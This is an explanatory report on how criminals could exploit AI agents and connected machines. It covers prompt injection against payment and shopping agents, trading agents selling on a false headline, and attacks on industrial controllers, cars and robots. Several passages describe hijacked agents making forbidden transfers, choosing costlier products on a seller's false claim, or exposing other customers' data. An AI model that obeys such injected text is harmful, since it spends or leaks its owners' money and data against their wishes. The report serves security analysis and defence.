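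Such an email may fool the firm's agent even if a controller spots the scam, or the agent may give the controller a misleading summary. The office building's invoice agent would probably have refused to pay without a matching order, but an agent that only checked that an invoice looked plausible would lack that protection.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured how often people could talk a payment agent into breaking its rules. The company APort ran a public competition with $6,500 in prizes, in which participants tried to make an agent at a simulated bank pay someone it was not allowed to pay. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 recent models. In the three settings that allowed payments only to named recipients, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs, or about one in 550. When a fixed program checked each recipient before the transfer, there were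 none in 69,297 runs. APort develops such checks, so it has an interest in this result, though it has published the data.

The average covers large differences between attackers, with two of 790 competition sessions producing half of the forbidden transfers. Participants had written their attempts for the competition's own agent, not for the 14 models, and they could talk to that agent directly, which the sender of an invoice usually cannot do. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled criminal could do after practising on the same model.

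Spending limits can also fail. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models lifted their users' spending caps in Cornell Tech and Yale tests that gave the agents access to the means of approving the change.

### Valid signatures on unwanted purchases

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that shops and payment companies can check whether a user authorised an agent's purchase. It relies on payment mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signature shows which key approved the record and whether the record was later changed.

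When the user is present, the agent puts together a basket and the shop signs it. The user then approves the purchase on a screen that no language model controls, which produces one mandate for the shop and another for the payment companies. Both contain the same digital fingerprint of the signed basket, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails.

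A version released in April 2026 added support for purchases made while the user is away. The user signs limits in advance, and the agent later signs each purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check that the purchase falls within those limits.

None of these checks covers how the agent chose what to put in the basket. Suppose the manager of the office building asks the agent to buy a suitable thermostat for up to $100. One shop lists a $40 model and a $90 model, and a false claim in its description leads the agent to choose the more expensive one. The shop signs the basket and the agent signs the $90 payment. Both signatures are valid and the amount is below the limit, but the manager would have wanted the $40 model.

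*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes the first published tests of such attacks on AP2. The researchers built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to find basketball shoes. Without interference, it ranked suitable products first. When a seller's description contained instructions for the agent, it ranked that seller's product first in all ten trials, and in six the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. The user still had to approve the basket before any purchase. In another test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal a different customer's data in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true success rate of this second attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

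In a larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested whether a dishonest seller could cause similar failures when the user was honest. They used the small Gemini models that Google's sample agents run on by default. In 90 per cent of attempts, the seller's text made the agent look up another customer's payment methods. In 56 per cent, the text led to a basket that differed from what the user had seen. In 73.3 per cent, a single factual claim made the agent switch from a cheaper product to a more expensive one.

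The last attack is the hardest to defend against, because a model can learn to ignore instructions from a seller, but a shopping agent has to consider facts about products. The attack worked to some extent on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, and on Google's consumer assistant. But it worked on a model from another company only 1.2 per cent of the time, so developers can probably remove much of the weakness through training. Buyers can't easily find out which agents have had that training.

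Google's security document for AP2 calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on limits in the mandates to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for when the user is present omitted those limits, so a developer who copied it would have to add them. The sample for when the user is absent did restrict the amount and the recipients.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined the newer version of AP2 more broadly in *Beyond the Mandate*. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high in at least one of five system configurations. They demonstrated all eight on a test system they built, because no complete public deployment existed. Their results therefore show what AP2's signatures leave unprotected, but not how often customers lose money.

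### Trading agents and false news

A criminal can profit from someone else's trading agent without making it pay anyone. In 2000, a man who had bet that shares in the technology company Emulex would fall wrote a fake press release about the company. The release cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

Wang and Saxena gave the same release to agents running on three current models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three sold their entire holding, and also did so after a single invented headline. They reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that both checked where a story came from and compared it with other sources before trading.

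They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate simulation without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell turned a 9.2 per cent drop, about the size of the 2010 flash crash, into one of 17.3 per cent. The trading pause that US exchanges use to interrupt sudden price moves did not start in any of 300 runs with a false headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model prevented both effects.

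The crashes depend on assumptions that may not hold in a real market. Each simulated agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived at almost the same time. Real investors use different models and instructions, and some of their agents would presumably keep their holdings or buy. The finding that a single agent will sell in response to a false story does not depend on these assumptions. Such a sale can leave the owner with a permanent loss even if the price recovers an hour later.

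### Why the money cases did not become extortion

None of the published accounts of these cases mentions a ransom demand, which is unsurprising when an attacker can take the money directly. An attacker who spreads false news to trading agents profits from the price change and has no need to contact the owners.

The public record is also uneven. Anyone can inspect transfers on a public blockchain, so a large theft from a crypto agent quickly becomes news, whereas a firm whose agent paid a false invoice may tell only its bank.

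The negotiations over the DRB tokens came closest to a ransom, since the thief kept a share and returned the rest. They differed from extortion because the victims had the stronger position once they knew who he was. A thief has more reason to bargain when the stolen property is worth more to its owner than to any buyer. That gap can be large, as with the Lobstar Wilde tokens, which sold for about a tenth of their value on paper. A thief has much less reason to bargain over money that holds its value when sold, such as dollars or bitcoin.

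Account records may be more useful to an extortionist than the money. An agent that pays bills can often see the owner's other payments, which may include fees to a clinic or divorce lawyer, or a settlement with a former employee. In the AP2 tests, some agents also exposed another customer's details. In Louck and colleagues' attack, these were labels such as a card's type and last four digits, which would help a fraudster more than a blackmailer.

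Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, found that an outsider could make the assistant at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, show a customer a convincing, personalised phishing message. They reported no real victims. Their company, Blue41, sells protection against such attacks.

None of this research documents a threat to publish someone's payment history. Such a threat would be less likely to succeed now that, as described earlier, few victims pay for silence. Still, payment controls do not address this risk. A hijacker may be able to read years of transactions through an agent that can spend only $200 a day. A bank may refund a fraudulent transfer, but it cannot undo the exposure of those records.

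## Attacks on industrial and building controls

Unlike stolen money, a hijacked heating system or production line is worth little to a criminal unless its owner pays to get it back. Extortionists have collected large ransoms from companies whose machines had stopped, but they usually caused the stoppages by disabling office computers. Attackers who controlled machinery directly seem mostly to have wanted to cause damage.

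### How a controller runs a machine

Operational technology consists of computers that monitor or control physical processes. Its basic part is the controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates actuators.

Suppose a sensor in the small office building reports that a room is at 17°C, and the target is 20°C. A simple controller opens the heating valve in proportion to the gap:

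valve opening = gain × (target − measured temperature)

If the gain is 20 per cent per degree, a gap of 3 degrees opens the valve to 60 per cent. Hot water flows into the radiator, the room warms to 19°C, and the controller reduces the opening to 20 per cent. The controller repeats the calculation every few seconds, or many times a second on a fast machine. With this formula alone, the room would never quite reach 20°C, because the valve closes completely at that temperature. Most controllers therefore add a correction that grows the longer a gap lasts.

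An operator's screen shows the readings and lets a person change the target. The controller keeps working without the screen, so the room stays warm if the screen fails.

An outsider can disturb this loop without damaging any of its parts. If the outsider lowers the target to 5°C or sends the controller a false reading of 25°C, the controller will let the room go cold. The outsider could also falsify the temperature on the staff's screen so that it looks normal and they don't investigate.

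Companies connect these systems to their office networks so that production software can send orders to the factory and collect measurements for managers, and so that outside engineers can log in to repair faults without travelling. Careful companies put a firewall and intermediate servers between the office and the controllers, but others leave a controller directly reachable from the internet.

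An attacker can stop a factory by sending commands to its machines or by disabling the office computers that tell it what to make. Ransomware gangs have mostly disabled the office computers.

### When an office attack stops production

Three attacks on large companies show how much damage this can do.

| Company | Interruption | Cost | Ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro, Norwegian aluminium producer, March 2019 | Worst-hit division at about half its normal output in the first days | About $71 million | Demanded but not paid |
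| Colonial Pipeline, US fuel carrier, May 2021 | Five days | $4.4 million ransom, plus losses the company did not publish in full | Demanded and paid |
| Jaguar Land Rover, British carmaker, September 2025 | About five weeks | £196 million for the company in one quarter; an estimated £1.9 billion for the UK economy | No demand, according to reporting in 2026 |

The attackers encrypted files on thousands of computers across Norsk Hydro's 170 sites. The smelters kept running, but staff did more of the work by hand. The division that presses aluminium into shapes suffered more, because its staff could no longer look up customers' orders. Some plants worked from paper printouts. The attackers left a ransom note that gave no price, and the company had to write to them to learn it. Norsk Hydro refused to pay and restored its systems from backups.

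Colonial's pipeline carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The gang, DarkSide, had encrypted office systems, and there is no public evidence that it reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself because it could not yet rule out the attack spreading. It paid 75 bitcoin the next day.

The decryption tool Colonial paid for worked, but so slowly that the company relied largely on its own backups, according to Bloomberg. In the terms used earlier, p was high but V turned out to be small, which Colonial could not have known when it paid. A month later, the US Department of Justice seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, which were worth only about $2.3 million by then because the price had fallen.

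Jaguar Land Rover also shut down its own systems to contain an attack. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated the damage at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) gives about the same amount, US$2.5 billion. An extortionist could not have got anything like that sum from Jaguar Land Rover, since a company deciding whether to pay has little reason to count its suppliers' losses.

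If nobody ever made a demand, the criminals or state agents behind the most expensive of the three attacks got no money from the victim. A loose collective of cybercriminals claimed responsibility at first, but The Star reported in June 2026 that investigators had come to believe Russians were behind what it still called a ransomware attack. That could mean Russian criminals or the Russian state. The lack of a demand would fit sabotage, but it would also fit criminals who lost their nerve once the attack became a national crisis.

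In all three cases, the company could have operated much of its machinery, but it lacked the information to do so usefully or wasn't confident that it could do so safely. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found in its review of 2024 that about a quarter of the ransomware cases it observed shut down an industrial site completely. Attackers did not have to understand the machines to cause those shutdowns.

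### Attacks that command the machinery

Triton, discovered in 2017, is the best-known attack on a plant's last line of defence. The attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers act as a safety interlock, which works separately from the control software and blocks dangerous physical states, for example by shutting the plant down if the pressure rises too far. An error in the attackers' software caused the safety controllers to shut down part of the plant, and engineers investigating the shutdown found the intrusion.

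Nobody demanded money in the Triton attack, which the US government later linked to a Russian state research institute that it then sanctioned. An attacker who could disable a safety interlock could make a frightening threat, but the Triton attackers had apparently spent almost a year in the company's networks and had written software for one make of safety controller. Few criminals would put that much work into a single victim when they could encrypt an office network in days.

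In January 2024, attackers sent commands to the controllers of a district heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, and left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days in freezing weather, according to Dragos. Unlike the caretaker who turns a valve by hand, a company that heats hundreds of buildings may need days to restore service, and people can come to harm in the meantime. Here too, the attackers seem to have made no demand.

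### LogicLocker and the search for a real case

In 2017 David Formby, Srikar Durbha and Raheem Beyah of the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether ransomware could take controllers hostage. *Out of Control* describes their program, LogicLocker. They built a miniature water treatment plant with pumps, tanks and three common controller models from two manufacturers. They used iodine in place of chlorine and put starch in the water, which would turn bright blue if the attacker added too much iodine.

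LogicLocker took over the controllers and locked out their legitimate users. It could then close valves, change the chlorine dose and show false readings. In the researchers' scenario, the attacker threatens to release a dangerous amount of chlorine into the water unless the city pays. The researchers also found that about 1,400 controllers of one of the models were reachable from the internet.

The scenario suits an extortionist better than most physical attacks, because the poisoning hasn't happened yet and the city may not know how to regain control quickly. The experiment could not show whether a real city would pay. A tabletop plant has no staff to shut a valve or test the water, and no separate limit on how much chlorine a pump can deliver. An owner with a saved copy of a controller's program may be able to reset or replace the device and reload the program. That would take time, but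 the city could cut off the chlorine pump in the meantime.

Nearly ten years later, there still seems to be no confirmed public case in which criminals locked industrial controllers and collected a ransom. A few incidents came close:

- Ransomware called EKANS, which researchers described in 2020, stopped certain industrial programs before encrypting the computers they ran on. It could blind operators, but Dragos found no ability to command the machinery.
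- In January 2023 the activist group GhostSec announced that it had encrypted an industrial device in Belarus. Security companies pointed out that the device was mainly a communications router running ordinary Linux, and the group does not appear to have asked for money.
- In 2021 attackers locked the owners out of about three-quarters of the automation devices in a German office building, including light switches and shutter controls. They had set a password using the devices' own security function. The security company Limes recovered the password from a device's memory.

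The attack on the German building is the closest real counterpart to LogicLocker. The attackers kept control of something the owner needed, and staff had to work the lights from the electrical panel. The attackers could have sold the password to the owner, much as a ransomware gang sells a key, but their motive never became clear, and the owner regained control without dealing with them.

An earlier victim of a building attack, a hotel in the Austrian Alps, did pay its attackers two bitcoin, then worth about €1,500. Ransomware had hit the hotel's computers in January 2017, and it could no longer program new key cards for its rooms. The attackers had disabled an office computer that the door locks depended on, but had sent no commands to the locks. The doors still opened from inside, contrary to news reports that the attackers had locked guests in their rooms.

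### The French supermarket attack

The largest publicly known attack of this kind on shops took place in France on the night of 11 to 12 October 2026. Commercial refrigerators regularly warm up briefly to melt the ice that builds up inside them. The attackers forced this defrosting function to run and raised its temperature. The refrigeration equipment followed its controllers' commands, and the food spoiled.

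ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the French government's formal attribution of the attack, reports that fires started in at least 15 cases.

Early counts of the affected stores were too low. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) repeated a broadcaster's figures of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 belonging to Coopérative U. By November CERT-FR put the total at about 700 retail sites, including Casino, Leclerc, Carrefour and Metro stores. That is roughly 7 per cent of France's 10,000 supermarkets. CERT-FR also knew of other victims in the food trade, including several small butchers, an abattoir and cooperative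 food factories. The same attackers had targeted equipment at small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

Estimates of the losses grew too. Xinhua's *Cyberattack on refrigeration systems hits French supermarkets* (2026) cited several million euros on the first day, while Intermarché alone later reported "tens of millions". The higher figure is plausible. *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two stores in the Alsatian town of Haguenau lost €270,000 of goods between them, an average of €135,000 each. At that rate, 300 stores would lose about €40 million and 700 about €95 million. Two stores are a very small sample, and they may have made the news because their losses were unusually large.

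### Why the refrigerators were reachable

Most of the reports concerned controllers made by Danfoss, a Danish company. B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026) reported that Danfoss had confirmed that a "limited number" of its systems were involved, most of them older products, and that the attack had not affected its own networks. The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026) reported that many of the units ran outdated firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware, or no longer received security updates.

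The attacks also affected controllers from a manufacturer other than Danfoss. *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Leclerc store in the south-west that lost its refrigeration even though it used devices from Dixell, a brand owned by the US company Copeland. At another store, near Bordeaux, a technician saw several settings change every second, faster than a person could have typed them. This suggests that a program was sending the commands, but it isn't evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can do the same.

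Shops connect their refrigerators to the internet partly because European food safety rules require them to keep timestamped temperature records and to have an alarm for abnormal rises. The connection also lets engineers repair faults remotely. In this case, it gave the attackers a way to spoil the food.

Two months earlier, researchers at the security company Claroty had shown that a compromised Danfoss controller could turn off the cooling and still report normal temperatures to staff. They found more than 2,700 of these controllers exposed to the internet. Martin cautions that nobody knew whether the October attackers had used the flaws Claroty found. Amir Preminger of Claroty told Poireault that the attack was unsophisticated but clearly deliberate, because entering one wrong value would not start a defrost. He compared it with a 2025 incident at an Israeli food plant, where an attacker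 had also forced refrigeration equipment to defrost, but he did not say that the same group was responsible.

### Who did it, and whether they wanted money

On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CERT-FR found that the attackers also used the servers from this attack to search for industrial equipment in a way already associated with the unit. They left traces of Farsi, and a propaganda outlet linked to Shahid Kaveh publicised the attack by 13 October. Prosecutors also found internet addresses that led to devices in Iran. An impostor could have planted the Farsi, and any outlet can publicise somebody else's attack. The servers are stronger evidence, although France has published only part of what it has.

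Iran denies involvement and blames the French government for the incidents, according to Euronews' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless accusations' on fridge cyberattacks* (2026).

Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, had already claimed responsibility on 4 November. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, noted that both groups had earlier been interested in refrigeration systems. The security company Forescout had counted more than 20 claimed attacks on such systems since January, including ten that Z-Pentest claimed on a single day. But independent investigators had not confirmed all those claims, and activist groups gain publicity from claiming attacks whether or not they carried them out.

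The groups made their claim just after a second wave of attacks. On 2 and 3 November, refrigeration failed at supermarkets in several other countries, including Sweden, Belgium, Luxembourg and Ireland. Around the same time, attackers tried to overheat refrigerators at French blood banks, but staff or security systems stopped them before they damaged any blood. ICTjournal's *Cyberattaques contre des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026) points out that France's accusation against Iran does not cover the attacks in other countries. The accusation does not cover the attack on the blood service either. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) later linked Shahid Kaveh to the wider attacks in Europe and to a wave of attacks on US industrial devices in 2024.

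No ransom demand has become public, and Reuters had found none by 13 October. In its November statement, the French government called the campaign the first on French soil "carried out purely for sabotage purposes" (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). Prosecutors are investigating organised cybercrime on behalf of a foreign power. They have sought international arrest warrants, and France wants European sanctions against those responsible.

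The attack would also have been a poor way to start a negotiation. The food had spoiled by the time most managers arrived in the morning, so an attacker could no longer offer to save it and could only have threatened to repeat the attack the next night. The shops could have countered that threat by disconnecting the controllers from the internet and having staff check the temperatures.

It is also unclear whom an extortionist would have demanded money from. Many French supermarkets belong to independent owners who share a brand. Intermarché's parent group said that its supplier, Danfoss, managed the affected systems and that it was up to Danfoss to file a criminal complaint. An attacker would have had to bargain with hundreds of owners, or persuade a supplier to pay for damage in shops it did not own.

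### Why criminals prefer the office

The cases suggest several reasons why extortionists have mostly left the machinery alone. Office networks are similar, so a gang can use the same tools against a school, a law firm and a carmaker. Controllers vary between manufacturers, and even two plants with identical controllers may use them for different things, so an attacker who wants to make a precise threat has to learn what each valve does at that plant.

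A gang that encrypts a company's office computers can sell it the decryption key, but a criminal who has overheated its freezer has nothing comparable to sell. An attack on office computers may also stop the machinery, as it did at Jaguar Land Rover, so attacking the controls directly takes extra work and adds little leverage.

Attacks that endanger the public also bring more police attention. Within a week of Colonial's shutdown, DarkSide announced that it was closing, saying it had lost access to its servers and some of its money. Other gangs noticed, and several criminal forums banned ransomware advertisements. This deterrent has limits, since gangs still attack hospitals.

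None of these reasons makes extortion through controllers impossible. Criminals may not have needed it while attacks on office computers paid well, and that could change as fewer victims pay.

### An agent with access to both sides

An AI agent could remove the first of these obstacles. To be useful in a building or factory, an agent may need to read email and maintenance requests on the office network and send commands to equipment on the control network. An outsider who hijacks the agent through an email would not have to break through the firewall between the two networks, because the owner has already allowed the agent through it.

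The outsider might also need less engineering knowledge. The office building's agent already has instructions or records that show which valve serves which floor, so an attacker could state a goal and leave the agent to work out the commands. The pro-Russian groups said they had used no malicious software on the refrigerators, only functions the systems already had. Whether or not that is true, a hijacked agent could work the same way, and its commands would look like its normal work.

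The harm a hijacker can do depends on where the agent sits in the control loop. If the agent only chooses a target temperature between 18 and 22°C, the controller will keep every room in that range even if the agent is hijacked. The agent in the office building opens and closes the valves directly, which gives a hijacker much more freedom.

Agents could also solve an attacker's problem of whom to extort. Suppose one maintenance company uses a single agent to manage the refrigerators of 700 independent shops. An outsider who hijacked that agent would have one company to threaten. At the Haguenau stores' average, the food at risk would be worth about €95 million.

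The company would still not pay that figure. Suppose it could protect every shop by revoking the agent's access and sending a technician to check the refrigerators, at €500 a visit, or €350,000 in total. If it could finish before the attacker acted, V would be about €350,000, less than 0.5% of the value of the food. If it had technicians for only 100 shops a day and could not revoke the agent's access centrally, some shops would remain at risk for a week, and V would be much higher.

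An agent is usually easier to disconnect than a controller, because controllers can keep running on their last safe settings without the agent. Disconnection would be a weaker defence if the owner had let the agent change passwords, because a hijacker could then lock everyone else out, as happened in the German office building. It would also be weaker if the owner no longer employed people who knew how to run the equipment without the agent. Norsk Hydro could fall back on workers who understood its machines, but a company that had relied on an agent for years might not have enough of them.

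There is no public case of such extortion through an agent, so the argument that agents make it easier rests on what they can access. The argument is strongest when one agent can read outside messages, control equipment directly and change who else has access. If a company's agent can only suggest settings to an operator, the company is still more likely to receive a ransom demand over encrypted office computers than over a hijacked agent.

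## Attacks on vehicles, robots and AI-controlled devices

An attacker who disables one car or robot has little leverage, because the owner can usually reset the machine or do without it for a few days. But many of these machines receive commands from a service run by their maker, and a flaw in that service can expose hundreds of thousands of them at once. Researchers found several such flaws in 2025 and 2026. Criminals have made a few ransom demands over household devices, but there seems to be no public case involving a hijacked car or robot.

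### How a machine receives its commands

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control the engine, brakes, locks and lights. They exchange messages over shared wiring called a CAN bus. In many cars, a computer on this wiring acts on any message in the right format, because it cannot check which computer sent it. Another computer runs the screen, music and maps, and a communications unit connects the car to the mobile network.

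When an owner unlocks a car from a phone, the app usually sends the request to the maker's cloud service, the computers the maker uses to communicate with its products. The service checks that the car belongs to the account holder and forwards the command to the car's communications unit. The unit sends a message over the car's internal wiring, and a motor turns the lock. The maker can also replace the car's firmware over the same connection. Most robot vacuums work similarly over home Wi-Fi.

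Some newer robots also use a language model to turn speech or images into actions. If someone asks for the red box on the table, the robot's software gives the model the request and a picture from the camera. The model chooses from the actions its developer has made available, such as walking to a place or grasping an object. A simpler program then works out the motor commands and keeps the robot balanced. Some models instead produce the movements directly.

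| Where the intruder gets in | What they could affect | How many machines |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and entertainment computer | Microphone, location and sound, and sometimes a way further in | One |
| Internal wiring | Lights, wipers and locks, and in some cars the engine or brakes | One |
| Maker's cloud service | Anything the maker lets owners or its own staff do remotely | Potentially every connected machine |
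| Update system | The firmware itself, including its safety limits | Every machine that installs the update |
| Language model | Any action the model can request | Any machine that takes in the misleading text or image |

The software around a model can also have ordinary flaws. In April 2026, the OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) recorded one in LeRobot, a program that runs AI models for robots. An attacker could take over the computer running the model without logging in or misleading the model, and no patch was available at the time.

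### From the Jeep recall to the BYD Shark 6

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a *Wired* journalist drove it on a motorway near St Louis. From a house about ten miles away, they operated the air conditioning, radio and wipers, then cut the transmission so that the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. In a car park they also disabled the brakes. They could control the steering only when the car was in reverse.

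Three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, roughly three times the 471,000 or so that the researchers had estimated were vulnerable. Owners had to install the new software from a USB stick or visit a dealer, which can take months across a whole fleet. But the mobile operator, Sprint, also blocked the route the researchers had used. An extortionist targeting Fiat Chrysler would have lost that route within days, while most of the cars still had the old software.

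In the best-known vehicle research of 2026, shown on the Australian television programme *Four Corners* in September, security researcher Dan Hreszczuk listened through the microphones of a BYD Shark 6 pickup truck, operated its door locks and turned off its headlights at night. The researchers' own account, Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026), explains that the programme had asked them to simulate the access a manufacturer has to its cars and show how someone could abuse it. They were not trying to find a way in from outside.

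The researchers needed physical access to install software on the truck's main screen, but could then control that software remotely. They had removed the truck's SIM card and used their own mobile connection, so they never touched BYD's cloud service. To control the lights and wipers, they connected a small computer to the truck's internal wiring to simulate a vehicle computer that an attacker had already taken over. Fortify Labs says the researchers could not access the cameras because BYD had separated the screen's software from more sensitive parts of the vehicle, but they did not test whether another flaw would have given them further access.

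BYD reproduced the flaw that let the researchers install their software. According to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026), the company objected that the app could not use the microphone or location until someone accepted an on-screen prompt. The prompt is a good defence against an app installed remotely, but a weaker one against a jealous partner, who could presumably accept it while installing the app. Fortify Labs withheld its method because it feared that stalkers and domestic abusers would use it.

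BYD promised to close the gap with a remote update. Zurvas (2026) reported in *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* that the company was still validating the fix and checking its other Australian models at the start of October. Zurvas, who writes for a car blog, considered the Four Corners programme heavily biased because it looked only at Chinese-built electric vehicles. Fortify Labs also thinks the risk applies to every manufacturer. Its experiment is useful evidence of what a person with the maker's access could do to a car, but it does not show how hard that access is to get.

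Cars may also have remote controls that the carmaker did not install. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines security systems that dealers fit and owners control from a phone over Bluetooth. It estimates that more than two million vehicles have a vulnerable system, and that tens of thousands have a vulnerable remote starter. An attacker has to come within Bluetooth range of each car, so these vulnerabilities are much more useful to car thieves than to extortionists.

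### One missing check in three products

In three recent cases, a manufacturer's cloud service confirmed that a user or device was genuine but did not check which machines that user or device was allowed to use.

In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 DJI robot vacuums in 24 countries, Fortune (2026) reports. He wanted to steer his own vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers treated him as the owner of all the vacuums, so he could see through their cameras, turn on their microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the problem, and DJI fixed it, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

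In the second case, a researcher known as tokay0 took the digital certificate from a Shark robot vacuum and found he could use it to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He tested this on two vacuums of his own. CyberInsider reports that he controlled a vacuum's movement, and that the machines he tested stored Wi-Fi passwords and maps of the home. Models with a camera also gave him live video.

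The much larger numbers in the headlines are inferred. Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw messages from about 1.5 million Shark devices in one region, and 673,816 of them sent replies suggesting they would accept commands. He did not take control of those devices, so nobody knows how many he could have controlled. A criminal would still have needed only a small fraction of them to cause the maker a great deal of trouble.

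Tom's Hardware reports that tokay0 first told the maker, SharkNinja, about the flaw on 1 March and that it was still unpatched when he published. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, dates the patch to 20 July, 141 days after the first report. SharkNinja later told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). Because the fault was in the cloud service, the company could fix it without asking owners to install anything.

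The third case is the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot that could hurt someone. It weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) and costs around $20,000. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the EDU version, which universities and laboratories use. In August 2026 he disclosed two separate ways to take full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. One began over Bluetooth, without pairing with the robot, and relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which would give a robot's secret key to anyone with an account.

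Laflamme also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that he tested this on only two robots in one room. A chain reaction through a warehouse is plausible but untested. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder with full control could do, including spying through the robot, disabling its collision detection and walking it off the owner's premises. Laflamme did not demonstrate every item on the list.

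Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in the summer, before Laflamme published, which stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it. It is less clear whether the robots themselves are fixed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an official record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. At the end of August there was no confirmed fixed version. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

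In September 2025, two other researchers disclosed an earlier flaw of this kind that affected two of Unitree's humanoids and two of its robot dogs. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports their warning that an infected robot could find and compromise others nearby without human help. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes another weakness, in how Unitree protects its update files. An outsider could alter the files and a robot would still accept them. As of February 2026, nobody had publicly shown a way to deliver an altered file to someone else's robot.

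Azdoufal's experience suggests that finding such flaws now takes less expertise. In a March 2026 study, an AI security agent examined consumer robots after receiving only the product's name and access to it. Robot hacking used to require knowledge of how several unusual systems fit together, but a contributor to the study concludes in a retrospective published by the security company IOActive (2026) that this barrier "no longer exists". That is probably exaggerated for harder cases, since Laflamme still needed three months.

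### What a database of robot flaws can show

On 2 December 2026 a group called the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 records the group assessed, 897, or 79 per cent, describe weaknesses that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby. Only eight require someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably need an attacker who can already run software on the machine.

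Only 255 of the records are specific to robots. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of these, or about half, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the flaws over a network without logging in or needing the owner to do anything. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect people's physical safety, but it had not seen attackers use them that way.

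These figures count published flaws, not vulnerable robots or attacks. A flaw may affect a single research prototype or a million vacuums, and the database will contain more flaws in products that researchers can afford to buy. Where no fix is listed, the maker may have released one without announcing it. The security company VicOne, which sells protection for vehicles and robots, helped build the database. CTFtime, a site that lists hacking events, describes the community's conference village as the work of VicOne's researchers.

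The slow fixes matter more to an extortionist than the number of flaws, because an attacker has leverage only until the owner or maker blocks their access. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, was also in the news that week. INCIBE had published three flaws in it, and none had a fix. Someone on the robot's own Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. This lock-out is closer to ransomware than most of the other effects in this research, although the attacker has to stay within reach of the robot.

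### Hijacking through the AI model

In the Unitree and Shark cases, the researchers exploited ordinary software. Other researchers have controlled machines by giving misleading text or images to the AI models that direct those machines.

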